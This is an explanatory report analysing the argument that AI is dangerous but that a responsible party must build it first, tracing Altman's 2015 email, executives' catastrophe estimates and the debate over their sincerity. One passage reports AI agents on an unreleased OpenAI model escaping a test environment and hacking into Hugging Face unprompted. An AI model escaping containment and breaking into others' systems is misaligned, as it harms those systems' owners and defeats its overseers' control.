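# AI as a danger and a race: the argument that the responsible party must build it first

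## What the danger-and-race story says

The danger-and-race story is a common argument that artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic, that others will build it anyway, and that the responsible party must therefore build it first. Founders of AI companies make this argument about other companies, and governments about other countries. Sam Altman gave a short early version in an email to Elon Musk on May 25, 2015, some months before the two helped found OpenAI.

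### The email

Altman was then president of Y Combinator (YC), which funds and advises startups. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the six-sentence message from the record of Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman.

"Been thinking a lot about whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI," Altman begins. He doesn't name a danger, but he probably saw one if he was wondering whether AI could be stopped. He had been more explicit in public that March, when he called for governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, arguing that regulation is a good thing "when the survival of humanity is in question".

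He answers his own question with "almost definitely not", but the email gives no reasons. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave some in 2023, in *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that stopping would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the cost of building falls every year, the number of builders grows, and even a global surveillance regime might not work.

Altman continues that if it is going to happen anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". This assumes that being first settles something important and that Google would be a worse winner than the alternative. Altman defends neither assumption in the email. Musk has since given a reason for distrusting Google. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that he traced OpenAI's origin to an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans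 over machines.

The next step is a proposal that YC start "a Manhattan Project for AI", named after the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The argument moves from "someone other than Google" to "we" without a reason for choosing YC, though the first description fit many others in 2015. The last two sentences are meant to show that this builder can be trusted. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked, and the project would support all regulation.

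Altman does not ask whether a second serious laboratory might make Google go faster. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "Probably worth a conversation". Eleven years later, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk said that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced its rival Anthropic, had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow. He owns a competing company and has sued OpenAI, so his verdict calls for some caution, but Altman still needed to ask in 2015 how Google would respond.

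### Five premises and a conclusion

Altman plainly did not use "AI" to mean the software of 2015. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter standard, the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. A frontier company trains the most capable AI models of its time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in February 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier.

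With the gaps filled in, the reasoning of the email looks like this:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Someone will build it anyway.
3. Whoever is first decides the outcome.
4. We are more responsible than the others.
5. Our joining adds less risk than it removes.

Therefore, we should build it first.

The argument needs each of its premises. Without the danger, building the technology first would be an ordinary business plan with no claim to be a duty. If nobody else were going to build it, the safest course would be for nobody to build it. Some people accept that others will go ahead but would gladly stop if the others did too. This position, called conditional restraint, does not lead directly to building first. If the first builder did not decide the outcome, a careful company could come second and learn from the leader's accidents. And if that company were no more responsible than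 the rest, it might do better to help whichever builder is the most careful.

The argument needs the premise about joining, which is the easiest of the five to overlook because the other four seem to be enough. Suppose Google, working alone, would have taken twenty years and been moderately careful. A more careful rival appears, both hurry, and the rival wins after ten years. Even though the more careful builder won, the world may be worse off than if Google had never had a competitor, because there were ten fewer years for safety research.

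In its strongest form, the claim that the first builder decides the outcome is that being first brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals for good. A looser form is winner-take-all, in which whoever builds the decisive AI first gets nearly all the power or profit. Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, fits either form, as does Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark about the leader in AI ruling the world.

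The closest scholarly reconstruction of this story, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or probably will. The reconstruction differs slightly from the story because it treats danger from the AI itself as a drawback that many advocates of racing concede, rather than as one of the assumptions behind their view.

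The difference arises because the two philosophers are examining national self-interest. A country might have a selfish reason to race even if its victory did the rest of the world no good. They distinguish this from the moral argument that an actor should race because its winning would be much better for the world, which they consider more demanding. The danger-and-race story is a moral argument, so "we are more responsible" has to mean better for everyone, including people in the rival country. Evidence that losing would hurt us does not establish that.

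### Argument, frame and narrative

So far this report has presented the story as an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines an argument as a structure in which premises support a conclusion. We can check an argument by asking whether its premises are true and whether its conclusion follows from them. But most people encounter the story as a frame or a narrative, and these work differently from arguments.

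A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. In *Framing*, the communication scholar Entman (1993) describes framing as selecting parts of an issue and making them more prominent, and stresses that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. His main illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When told that the cautious program would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent chose the same program when told that 400 people would die.

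CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compared four frames for AI in news articles, including AI as a competition and AI as an economic gold rush. Two frames matter most for the danger-and-race story. The danger frame presents AI mainly as a possible cause of catastrophe, including loss of human control or human extinction. The competition frame presents it mainly as a contest between companies or countries that someone will win. A writer can use either frame without the other.

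A narrative adds people and events. *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework* (Jones, McBeth and Shanahan, 2022) lists its usual elements as a setting, characters (typically victims, villains and heroes), a plot and a moral, which in politics is usually a policy or a call to action. A narrative needs at least one character and some reference to the issue, so having Google as a character is enough for Altman's email to qualify. In the full version, humanity is the potential victim, a reckless rival is the villain and the responsible builder is the hero. A reader who accepts the builder as the hero has already granted, without seeing any evidence, that "we" are more responsible.

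Headlines can convey the argument while stating only part of it. Lyall, in *The AI reckoning*, reports remarks by Amodei under a headline that goes from job losses to "why democracy must win the race". This headline includes the danger and the conclusion, with "democracy" as the responsible party. Readers have to supply the assumptions that the race will go on whatever democracies do, that winning it settles matters, and that running in it does not make the danger worse. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* had a headline about a possible ending in which a single firm "Melts Everyone Else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. That headline uses an image to present the idea that one builder could shut out all others, without arguing for it or indicating which firm should be the one to do it.

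Selective reporting can also leave the race out of the story. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015), which covered Altman's March 2015 post, put regulation in the headline. But in the passage it quoted, Altman hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

### Four things called a race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defense analyst Paul Scharre defined an arms race strictly, as two or more countries raising military spending at abnormal rates because of each other. By the measure he borrowed, military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 percent a year, and by more than 10 percent in an arms race. He found no arms race in AI by this definition. One estimate for 2020 put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez,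 Scharre still put AI's share at roughly 1 percent.

In a commercial contest, companies compete for customers, researchers and chips, several can prosper at once, and the lead can change hands every few months. Officials often blend this with military rivalry. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), promises "broad economic and military benefits" to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem.

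The law professors Arbel and Tokson object that a race implies a finish line and that AI competition has none. The space race, by contrast, had the goal of landing on the Moon. Their objection is fair for the commercial and military senses of "race", but advocates of racing to AGI do have a finish line in mind, a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it in their definition of a race for this reason, remarking that "there is no GDP race". So fierce competition between companies, or growing military purchases of AI, is not evidence for the sort of race the story requires unless someone also shows that the finish line exists.

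The remaining two senses concern how competition affects safety. In a race to the bottom, each party cuts safety to keep up with the others. Scharre's article illustrates how this can happen with the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition, and the condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program manager blamed a funding deadline, and a rival would have added to the pressure. A race to the top is Anthropic's name for competition in which one company's safety practices push others to match them. Any contest could become either kind of race, and the premise that our joining removes more risk than it adds depends heavily on which kind it becomes.

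### Four things "build it first" can mean

The email proposed joining the leading group. A careful company with a place there might set standards, attract good safety researchers and influence governments without being first. This is probably the easiest version of the argument to defend, but it fits badly with the premise that whoever is first decides the outcome, because that premise makes third place worth little. OpenAI's founders soon wanted more. By July 2017 one of them, Ilya Sutskever, was writing that the company needed to "Have the best AI results each year", in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published.

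Staying ahead in AI is a different aim from building it first. Anthropic argued in a 2026 paper on the United States and China that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. The leading side can keep its lead even if both sides slow down.

Speeding up makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, whoever builds it, and may not even lengthen the leader's lead. Arbel and Tokson give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. This is one case, and DeepSeek may already have been working on such a model. Still, anyone who argues for speeding up to stay ahead has to show that rivals won't speed up too.

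A country can hold rivals back, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips, without speeding up its own AI development. Amodei told ChinaTalk that supporting such export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". That seems right, provided the leader uses the time it gains to work on safety. The controls are in some tension with the premise that someone will build powerful AI anyway, because the better they work, the longer rivals would take to build it.

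Speakers tend to ask for several of these at once. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues quote. The two goals need separate defenses, because successfully slowing rivals weakens the case for accelerating. A country with a secure two-year lead has a reason to protect it, and perhaps to use a year of it for safety work, but nothing in the danger-and-race story so far is a reason for that country to go faster.

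## The danger premise: executives who warn of catastrophe while speeding up

The heads of the frontier companies mostly accept the first premise, that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have kept building it. On September 11, 2026, eight days after OpenAI released its flagship model, Astra, Altman said that no gamble with humanity is acceptable, in an interview reported the next day (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Some critics conclude that such warnings are a kind of advertising. The executives themselves usually give some part of the danger-and-race argument, that the danger is real and that stepping aside would make it worse.

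### The odds and what they refer to

AI researchers use "p(doom)" for the probability that AI destroys humanity. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his on September 17, 2025, he said he hated the term but gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Those figures leave no room for outcomes in between, so he was probably conveying alarm rather than reporting a calculation. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had put his range at 10 to 25 percent.

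Musk has given almost the same figure for several different events. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Windows Central noted that he did not explain how he got there. In Riyadh that October, he gave the same range for the chance that AI "goes bad". In 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz that annihilation within five to ten years was "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent". The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes both remarks. Extinction within ten years has to be less likely than extinction at any time, and "goes bad" covers more than extinction does. Since Musk's figure barely changes across these events, it is a rough impression at best.

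Altman tends to describe the worst case without giving odds. In January 2023 he called it "lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). By October 2025 he was less worried about a deliberate takeover than about AI persuading people by accident (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has also declined to give odds. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that a number would imply a precision nobody has, though he called the risk non-zero and probably not negligible. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told Fridman weeks earlier that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

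The estimate that alarmed the public in September 2026 came from someone lower in the hierarchy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Soon afterward, Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, wrote that an Anthropic researcher had predicted a greater than 10 percent chance by 2030. This seems to combine Hubinger's odds with an earlier date.

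Axios explains that people inside a laboratory can use "10 percent" to mean that they are extremely uncertain about a technology without precedent. Almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. The exact figure hardly matters for the danger premise, because a 2 percent risk of extinction would also be very serious. It matters more for judging the people who give it, who have to reconcile their figure with what their companies do.

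That comparison needs some care because these companies raise money and release models so often that nearly any warning falls close to one or the other. Anthropic raised billions at a $183 billion valuation in the same month that Amodei gave his 25 percent estimate, according to *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* (Shibu, 2025). Altman discussed his fears with the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025, in an interview that Lichtenberg (2025) likened to staring into the void, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks later. In September 2026 Amodei warned of AI agents taking over the internet, as ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reported, while his company prepared to go public.

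| Speaker and date | On the danger | The company in the same months | Reason for going on | Statement reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2023 | Worst case is "lights-out for all of us" | Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI; GPT-4 came out in March | The good case is "so unbelievably good" | Fortune |
| Musk, October 2024 | 10 to 20 percent that AI "goes bad" | xAI had just switched on its Colossus supercomputer | Better a participant than a spectator (said in 2023) | The Spectator |
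| Pichai, June 2025 | Underlying risk "actually pretty high" | Google put Gemini 2.5 Pro on general release | People will rally as the risk grows | Axios |
| Hassabis, July 2025 | No number, but not negligible | A Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | What AI could do for science and medicine | Fridman's podcast |
| Altman, July 2025 | Shared most of Von's doubts | OpenAI released GPT-5 in August | If OpenAI does not move quickly, someone else will | Lichtenberg |
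| Amodei, September 2025 | 25 percent that things go "really, really badly" | Anthropic closed its funding round | So significant a technology has to be built well | Axios |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents might take over the internet in six to twelve months without more time for safeguards | Anthropic was weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion | Slowing down takes coordination with rivals | ABC7 |
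| Altman, September 2026 | A 10 percent risk is unacceptable | OpenAI released Astra and put off its own share sale | OpenAI would stop if it could not build safely | Shontell |

### Musk, from the pause letter to xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Fortune's *Even OpenAI’s Sam Altman is startled by how powerful he’s become* (2023) names him among the signers. By mid-July he was presenting xAI, a company that aimed to build AGI. A Nevada filing had incorporated X.AI Corp. on March 9, about two weeks before the letter appeared, so he was not simply joining the race after failing to stop it. He may have hoped for a pause while preparing for the letter to fail, but a pause by the leaders would also have helped a new company with no model of its own.

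*Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) reports the reasons Musk gave in an audio talk on Twitter. He said AGI looked likely to happen, so the choice was to "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator can't do much to influence the outcome. He thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" and that xAI would build it. He also did not want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

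Musk assumed that others would build AGI anyway and that his version would be safer. His dislike of a single dominant company is a reason to join the leading group, and arguably a reason to hope that nobody finishes far ahead. He also had more options than being a spectator or a participant. He was neither when he signed the letter in March, and he had the money to pay for safety research or campaign for laws. He did not discuss how a rich new competitor would affect the pace of the others.

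Musk's company, xAI, then moved very fast. Hetzner (2024) reported in *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus* that xAI built its first supercomputer in Memphis in three months and meant to double it within a few more. xAI next planned to go from 100,000 of Nvidia's AI chips to more than a million. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said such data centers usually take three years, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI massively expands the world's largest AI supercomputer*. In a July 2026 letter to Musk, Democratic congressman Pallone (2026) described the "frantic pace" at which gas turbines for the data centers came online without air permits.

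In July 2025, shortly after its chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler", xAI announced Grok 4 as "the world's most powerful AI model" in a post that Fortune (2025) reproduced. Axios, in its report on Amodei, quotes Musk as saying after the release that AI would most likely be good, and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. He mentions no rival and no harm that xAI would prevent, so the remark is hard to reconcile with the argument that a responsible party must build AI first to protect people.

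SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported, and later raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public, according to Scientific American. Musk's competitors now use some of the computing power he assembled. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use the Colossus data centers, The Standard reported. Google's contract, for the equivalent of 110,000 Nvidia chips, is worth $920 million a month, according to Wccftech. Musk entered the race so that no single company would dominate it, and supplying several rivals serves that purpose, but it also helps all of them go faster.

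In September 2026 Musk agreed with Amodei that AI companies should slow down, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Three days later, a Fortune headline that ran beside *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) described Musk as living in a trailer to oversee "xAI's biggest expansion yet". Three days is too short to judge whether a company has changed course. But Musk has put the odds of catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent since early 2024 while his spending has grown enormously, and it is hard to see how he would have acted differently if he had put them at 1 percent.

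### Altman's interview of September 2026

On September 2, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". The second remark could also serve as marketing. Astra followed the next day, as Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* confirms. On September 7 Axios published a second interview, in which Altman was cheerful about what Astra would do for people with business ideas but no technical skill. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that the two interviews don't exactly contradict each other.

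After Coxon resigned, Altman gave an interview on September 11 to Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief. He told her that a 10 percent risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade would be unacceptable, and that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and would not. Shontell (2026) writes in *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* that he made a point of exempting Astra, which he does not consider an existential danger. As for unreleased models, Altman didn't think the company could "push much further on capabilities" without progress on monitoring models and making them follow human intentions, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

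He could draw on an accident from that summer, when AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Altman called the response OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in its safeguards and policy. Reports later emerged of OpenAI models turning up on a dozen other websites. Altman said the incidents were "all bad," though he resisted calling them a total loss of control.

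An executive speaking to a business magazine during a week of public panic will promise to be careful whatever he believes, so the parts of the interview that can be checked are better evidence than the rest. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public before 2027 because the moment was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns, and that he would have no trouble standing up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. Fortune reported that OpenAI had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards. Delaying the share sale is a more ambiguous sign of caution than pausing training, because widespread talk of extinction also makes it a bad time commercially to sell AI shares.

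Three days after the interview, Scribner's *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (2026) reported a post in which Altman described two ways AI could go very badly. People could lose control of it, or a single person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power over everyone else. The second danger matters to the danger-and-race story because it is more or less what a decisive strategic advantage would look like from the outside. Someone who fears that outcome has to explain why it would be acceptable for his own company to win.

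Altman's tone changed again within a month. On October 5, Fortune's *Sam Altman* page carried a headline in which he said the world should accept some "bad things" happening with AI. This may be consistent with the interview, since many bad things are far less severe than extinction.

### Do high odds and continued building conflict?

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if Anthropic stays out and 25 percent if it builds. Amodei could then honestly estimate the chance at 25 percent and believe that building makes people safer. But if the chance without Anthropic were only 20 percent, the same estimate would be a strong reason to close the company. We can't tell from the estimate alone which case he has in mind. Amodei, Musk and the rest have given their odds, but not what they think the odds would be if their own company had never existed.

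To believe the first version, Amodei must accept most of the story's remaining premises: that others will build the technology anyway, that Anthropic is more responsible than they are, and that by joining it removes more risk than it adds. He must also accept at least a weak version of the claim about being first, that a company near the front has influence over the result.

Amodei has stated some of this himself. In a January 2026 essay, previewed in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the coming period "turbulent and inevitable". At the Council on Foreign Relations, he attributed Anthropic's founding to the need to get such a significant technology right. On the afternoon he gave his 25 percent estimate, he also said that letting American companies sell AI chips to China might be the "most disastrous national security decision" of the presidential term, Axios (2025) reported.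 Together, these remarks imply that AI is dangerous, that someone will build it regardless, that Anthropic is careful and that China should be kept behind. If all four claims are true, he can warn about AI while building it without contradicting himself.

Executives could consistently warn of catastrophe and build AI even without rivals, if they thought the benefits justified the risk. They might accept a 25 percent chance of disaster for a 75 percent chance of curing most diseases. Musk seemed to reason this way at the Abundance Summit, where he thought AI worth pursuing despite the odds he had just given. Altman's contrast between "lights-out" and an unbelievably good future suggests the same reasoning. But this is an argument for building AI even if nobody else would, so it doesn't support the claim that the responsible party must build it first. It also means endangering several billion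 people who have not agreed to the risk.

Altman ruled out that argument in September 2026 by rejecting any gamble with humanity. Taken literally, his position also conflicts with the danger-and-race story. Under that story, a careful company facing a 10 percent risk should go ahead if it knows that its rivals would otherwise run a 15 percent risk. Altman said that nobody should take a risk like that. That leaves his promise to build only while it is safe and to stop in time, which is consistent as far as it goes. But in July 2025 his reason for hurrying was that someone else would move quickly if OpenAI did not. If that is still true, stopping would leave the dangerous part of the work to someone else. Altman needs either a way to make the others stop too, which may be why he hinted at a pact with them, or a willingness to stop even if the only result is that he loses the lead.

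Coxon agreed with the executives about the danger but drew the opposite conclusion from competition. He had moved to Anthropic for its reputation on safety. Within months he decided that competition and the race with China made it impossible for any company to do this work safely, according to a reporter on a PBS program that TPT carried. He left and called on the government to act. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, compares this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving an institution that has gone astray, and "voice", staying to change it. The executives chose voice, and Umoh argues that a warning must eventually lead the company to decide what it will do differently.

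Warning of catastrophe while speeding up is consistent only if the argument's other premises also hold. A high probability of catastrophe is, on its own, a reason to stop, and the higher it is, the stronger the evidence for those premises has to be.

### The dispute over motive

Many people doubt that the warnings are sincere. Axios reported that critics widely took Hubinger's estimate as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing before the share sale.

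Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way" for them to avoid the harms that AI already does. She finds the timing suspicious because the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centers was spreading and schools were banning AI from classrooms. She adds that the same people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety.

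The linguist Emily Bender is more doubtful about the technology itself. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project and argues that it was marketing from the start. She finds it "quite suspect" when promoters describe the source of their models' abilities as mysterious. She argues instead that a language model outputs likely next words and that the people testing it mistake the result for reasoning. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of paradise as two forms of the same belief in the technology's power. On this view, warnings that a chatbot's successor might overthrow humanity help promote the current chatbot.

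The argument combines the claim that warnings impress customers and investors with the claim that the products are much weaker than the warnings imply. Later evidence counts against the second claim. Fortune reported that an unreleased OpenAI system has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone asking them to. The first claim could still be right, since an accurate description of a powerful product can also help sell it.

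Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, answer the charge in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?*, a page that accompanies their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they told Altman and Musk before OpenAI was founded that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also advised Amodei against his push to scale AI up. Their main reply is that knowing whether warnings are profitable may help us judge how far to trust the executives, but not how a superintelligent machine would behave.

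The AI researcher David Krueger addressed the same charge before the ethics committee of Canada's House of Commons. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he called the corporate-stunt theory "demonstrably false" because the concern goes back decades. He conceded that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mostly desperate. They believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they want somebody to defuse the race. He said they continue because they expect someone else to build it if they don't, and because there is a great deal of money in it. He added that some of them would welcome AI replacing people.

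History supports Krueger's account of where the idea came from. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning within the decade, as ABC7 recounts. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has since put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, has no AI model to sell. Neither did Lina Khan when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission and guessed 15 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares are less detached because they had a book to promote. This history shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but they could still be using it to advertise, even if other people hold it for good reasons.

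### What would tell the explanations apart

If the warnings were advertising, they should be more frequent before fundraising and stop once they started to cost money. Hubinger's estimate came weeks before a share sale, but so many warnings come near a funding round that a few examples prove little. A proper test would compare several years of statements with the companies' financial calendars. Anthropic is known for publicizing AI's dangers, and by August 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, compared with roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, according to ThePrint, though that may be due entirely to a good product.

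Investors have not rewarded the most recent warnings. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the September scare, and Shontell's newsletter reported that S&P 500 futures were down 0.78 percent on the Monday morning as investors weighed a slowdown. Investors may have reacted more to the promise to slow down than to the talk of doom, so this evidence applies mainly to warnings that come with a commitment. Hubinger's message is harder to explain as advertising, because a company trying to impress customers does not usually tell them that it has no plan for controlling the product.

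If talk of extinction helped sell AI, other sellers would presumably use it, but most have played down the danger. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Huang, whose company has probably gained more from the boom than any other, told The New Yorker that year that he had never worried about the technology. Frightening talk may help a young company attract money and staff but be useless to an established one. In that case, advertising would explain OpenAI's warnings in 2015 but not Anthropic's in 2026.

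If Lennard's theory is right, executives will issue more warnings as complaints about present harms grow, and the same executives will resist rules about those harms. The timing of the warnings in September 2026 fits the theory, but the hacking incidents of July and Coxon's resignation explain it at least as well. Altman was also calling machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, when hardly anyone was protesting against data centers. Resistance to rules would be a better test, and running turbines without air permits is the kind of conduct Lennard has in mind. But this would test only what the warnings do for the companies, since a company could resist the rules while its chief executive sincerely worried about extinction.

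Sincere speakers should say the same thing in private as in public, and keep saying it when it hurts them. Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which he wondered whether humanity could be stopped from building AI, is evidence of sincerity. He had no product and did not expect the public to read it, though he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose support he wanted. His testimony to Congress in May 2023 is evidence against it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns but left out the threat to human existence. Two weeks later he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. If he had been using the danger as advertising, he would probably have mentioned extinction at a televised hearing, and a consistently candid man would have mentioned it too. Most likely, Altman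 believes in the danger and emphasizes it more or less depending on who is listening.

Better evidence may come from executives' private messages, or from a company's decision to give up revenue when its competitors do not. Lawsuits such as Musk's have made some of these messages public, and more of them would show what executives tell colleagues when there is nobody to persuade. If OpenAI withheld a finished and profitable model for many months while its competitors released theirs, it would be very hard to call the warnings publicity.

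### How a sincere speaker can still serve the company

The people who tell the danger-and-race story may all be sincere, but that would not make the story sound or stop it from being useful to them. Their agreement with each other is weak evidence that they are right, because people who disagreed would not be leading frontier companies. Yudkowsky and Soares advised three future founders against building. Anyone who found that advice convincing did not go on to found a frontier company, and people who are convinced later, like Coxon, tend to leave. Those who remain at the top accept the danger and also believe that their own participation helps.

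Money probably affects some of the executives' beliefs more than others. An executive gains little by misjudging whether superintelligence is dangerous, and he can check his judgment against Hinton and many other outsiders. But he has a great deal to lose by concluding that his company is no more careful than its competitors, or that its entry made them hurry, and few disinterested people can correct him on those questions. So even an executive who is honest about all of this may be reliable only about the danger.

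A frank warning also makes an executive more credible on everything else. People trust those who admit things against their own interest, so an executive who says that his product might kill everyone sounds responsible. His honesty about the danger thus leads listeners to accept the argument's second premise, that there is a responsible party to build it. He also cannot control what they conclude from the warning. An investor may hear mainly that the technology is immensely powerful, and an official may hear that a rival country must not get it first.

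In August 2026, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about AI escaping human control, and that fear of this could lead to a few companies or people controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. He runs one of the companies that would benefit from that fear.

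## The premise that someone else will build it anyway

An executive who believes AI is dangerous can justify building it to prevent that danger only if someone else would otherwise build it. In a 2015 email, Altman conflated two claims when he went from whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI to the need to beat Google. The inevitability claim is that somebody will build AGI whatever any one company or country does. The close-rival claim is that a particular competitor is near enough to build it soon if the leader slows down.

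### Inevitable does not mean soon

The inevitability claim is fairly strong over a long enough period, since one company could hardly prevent AGI forever by declining to build it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

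But none of this shows when anyone else would build AGI, and most of those 72 programs were presumably nowhere near success. Suppose the leading company could build AGI in five years and nobody else could do it in less than fifteen. Someone else would still build it eventually, but the leader could spend ten extra years on safety and still be first. If a rival were only one year behind, the leader could spend only one extra year. The case for hurrying depends on how far ahead the leader is, and the claim that someone else will build AGI anyway doesn't establish that.

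A close rival doesn't make AGI inevitable either. The rival might be willing to stop if the leader did, or unable to continue without the leader's work to copy. A company that is one year behind because it copies the leader, a pattern Arbel and Tokson describe in Lawfare, could take much longer than a year to build AGI if the leader stopped. The leader needs to know how long that would take, rather than how far apart their current models are.

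According to *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing commonly claim that China would race whatever the United States did, and conclude that diplomacy is not worth trying. This is a prediction about how Chinese leaders would respond to a diplomatic offer, and the current speed of Chinese laboratories is only weak evidence for it. The research group AI Impacts similarly distinguishes many people building AI very fast from a situation in which going fast is each player's best selfish strategy. People who hurry by mistake might change their minds, so it is a serious error to assume that they are "immovably committed".

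### How China took Google's place

Google was the rival in 2015. American fears of losing to China date from 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2021 a US national security commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, who had once run Google, warned that China's progress should concern all Americans.

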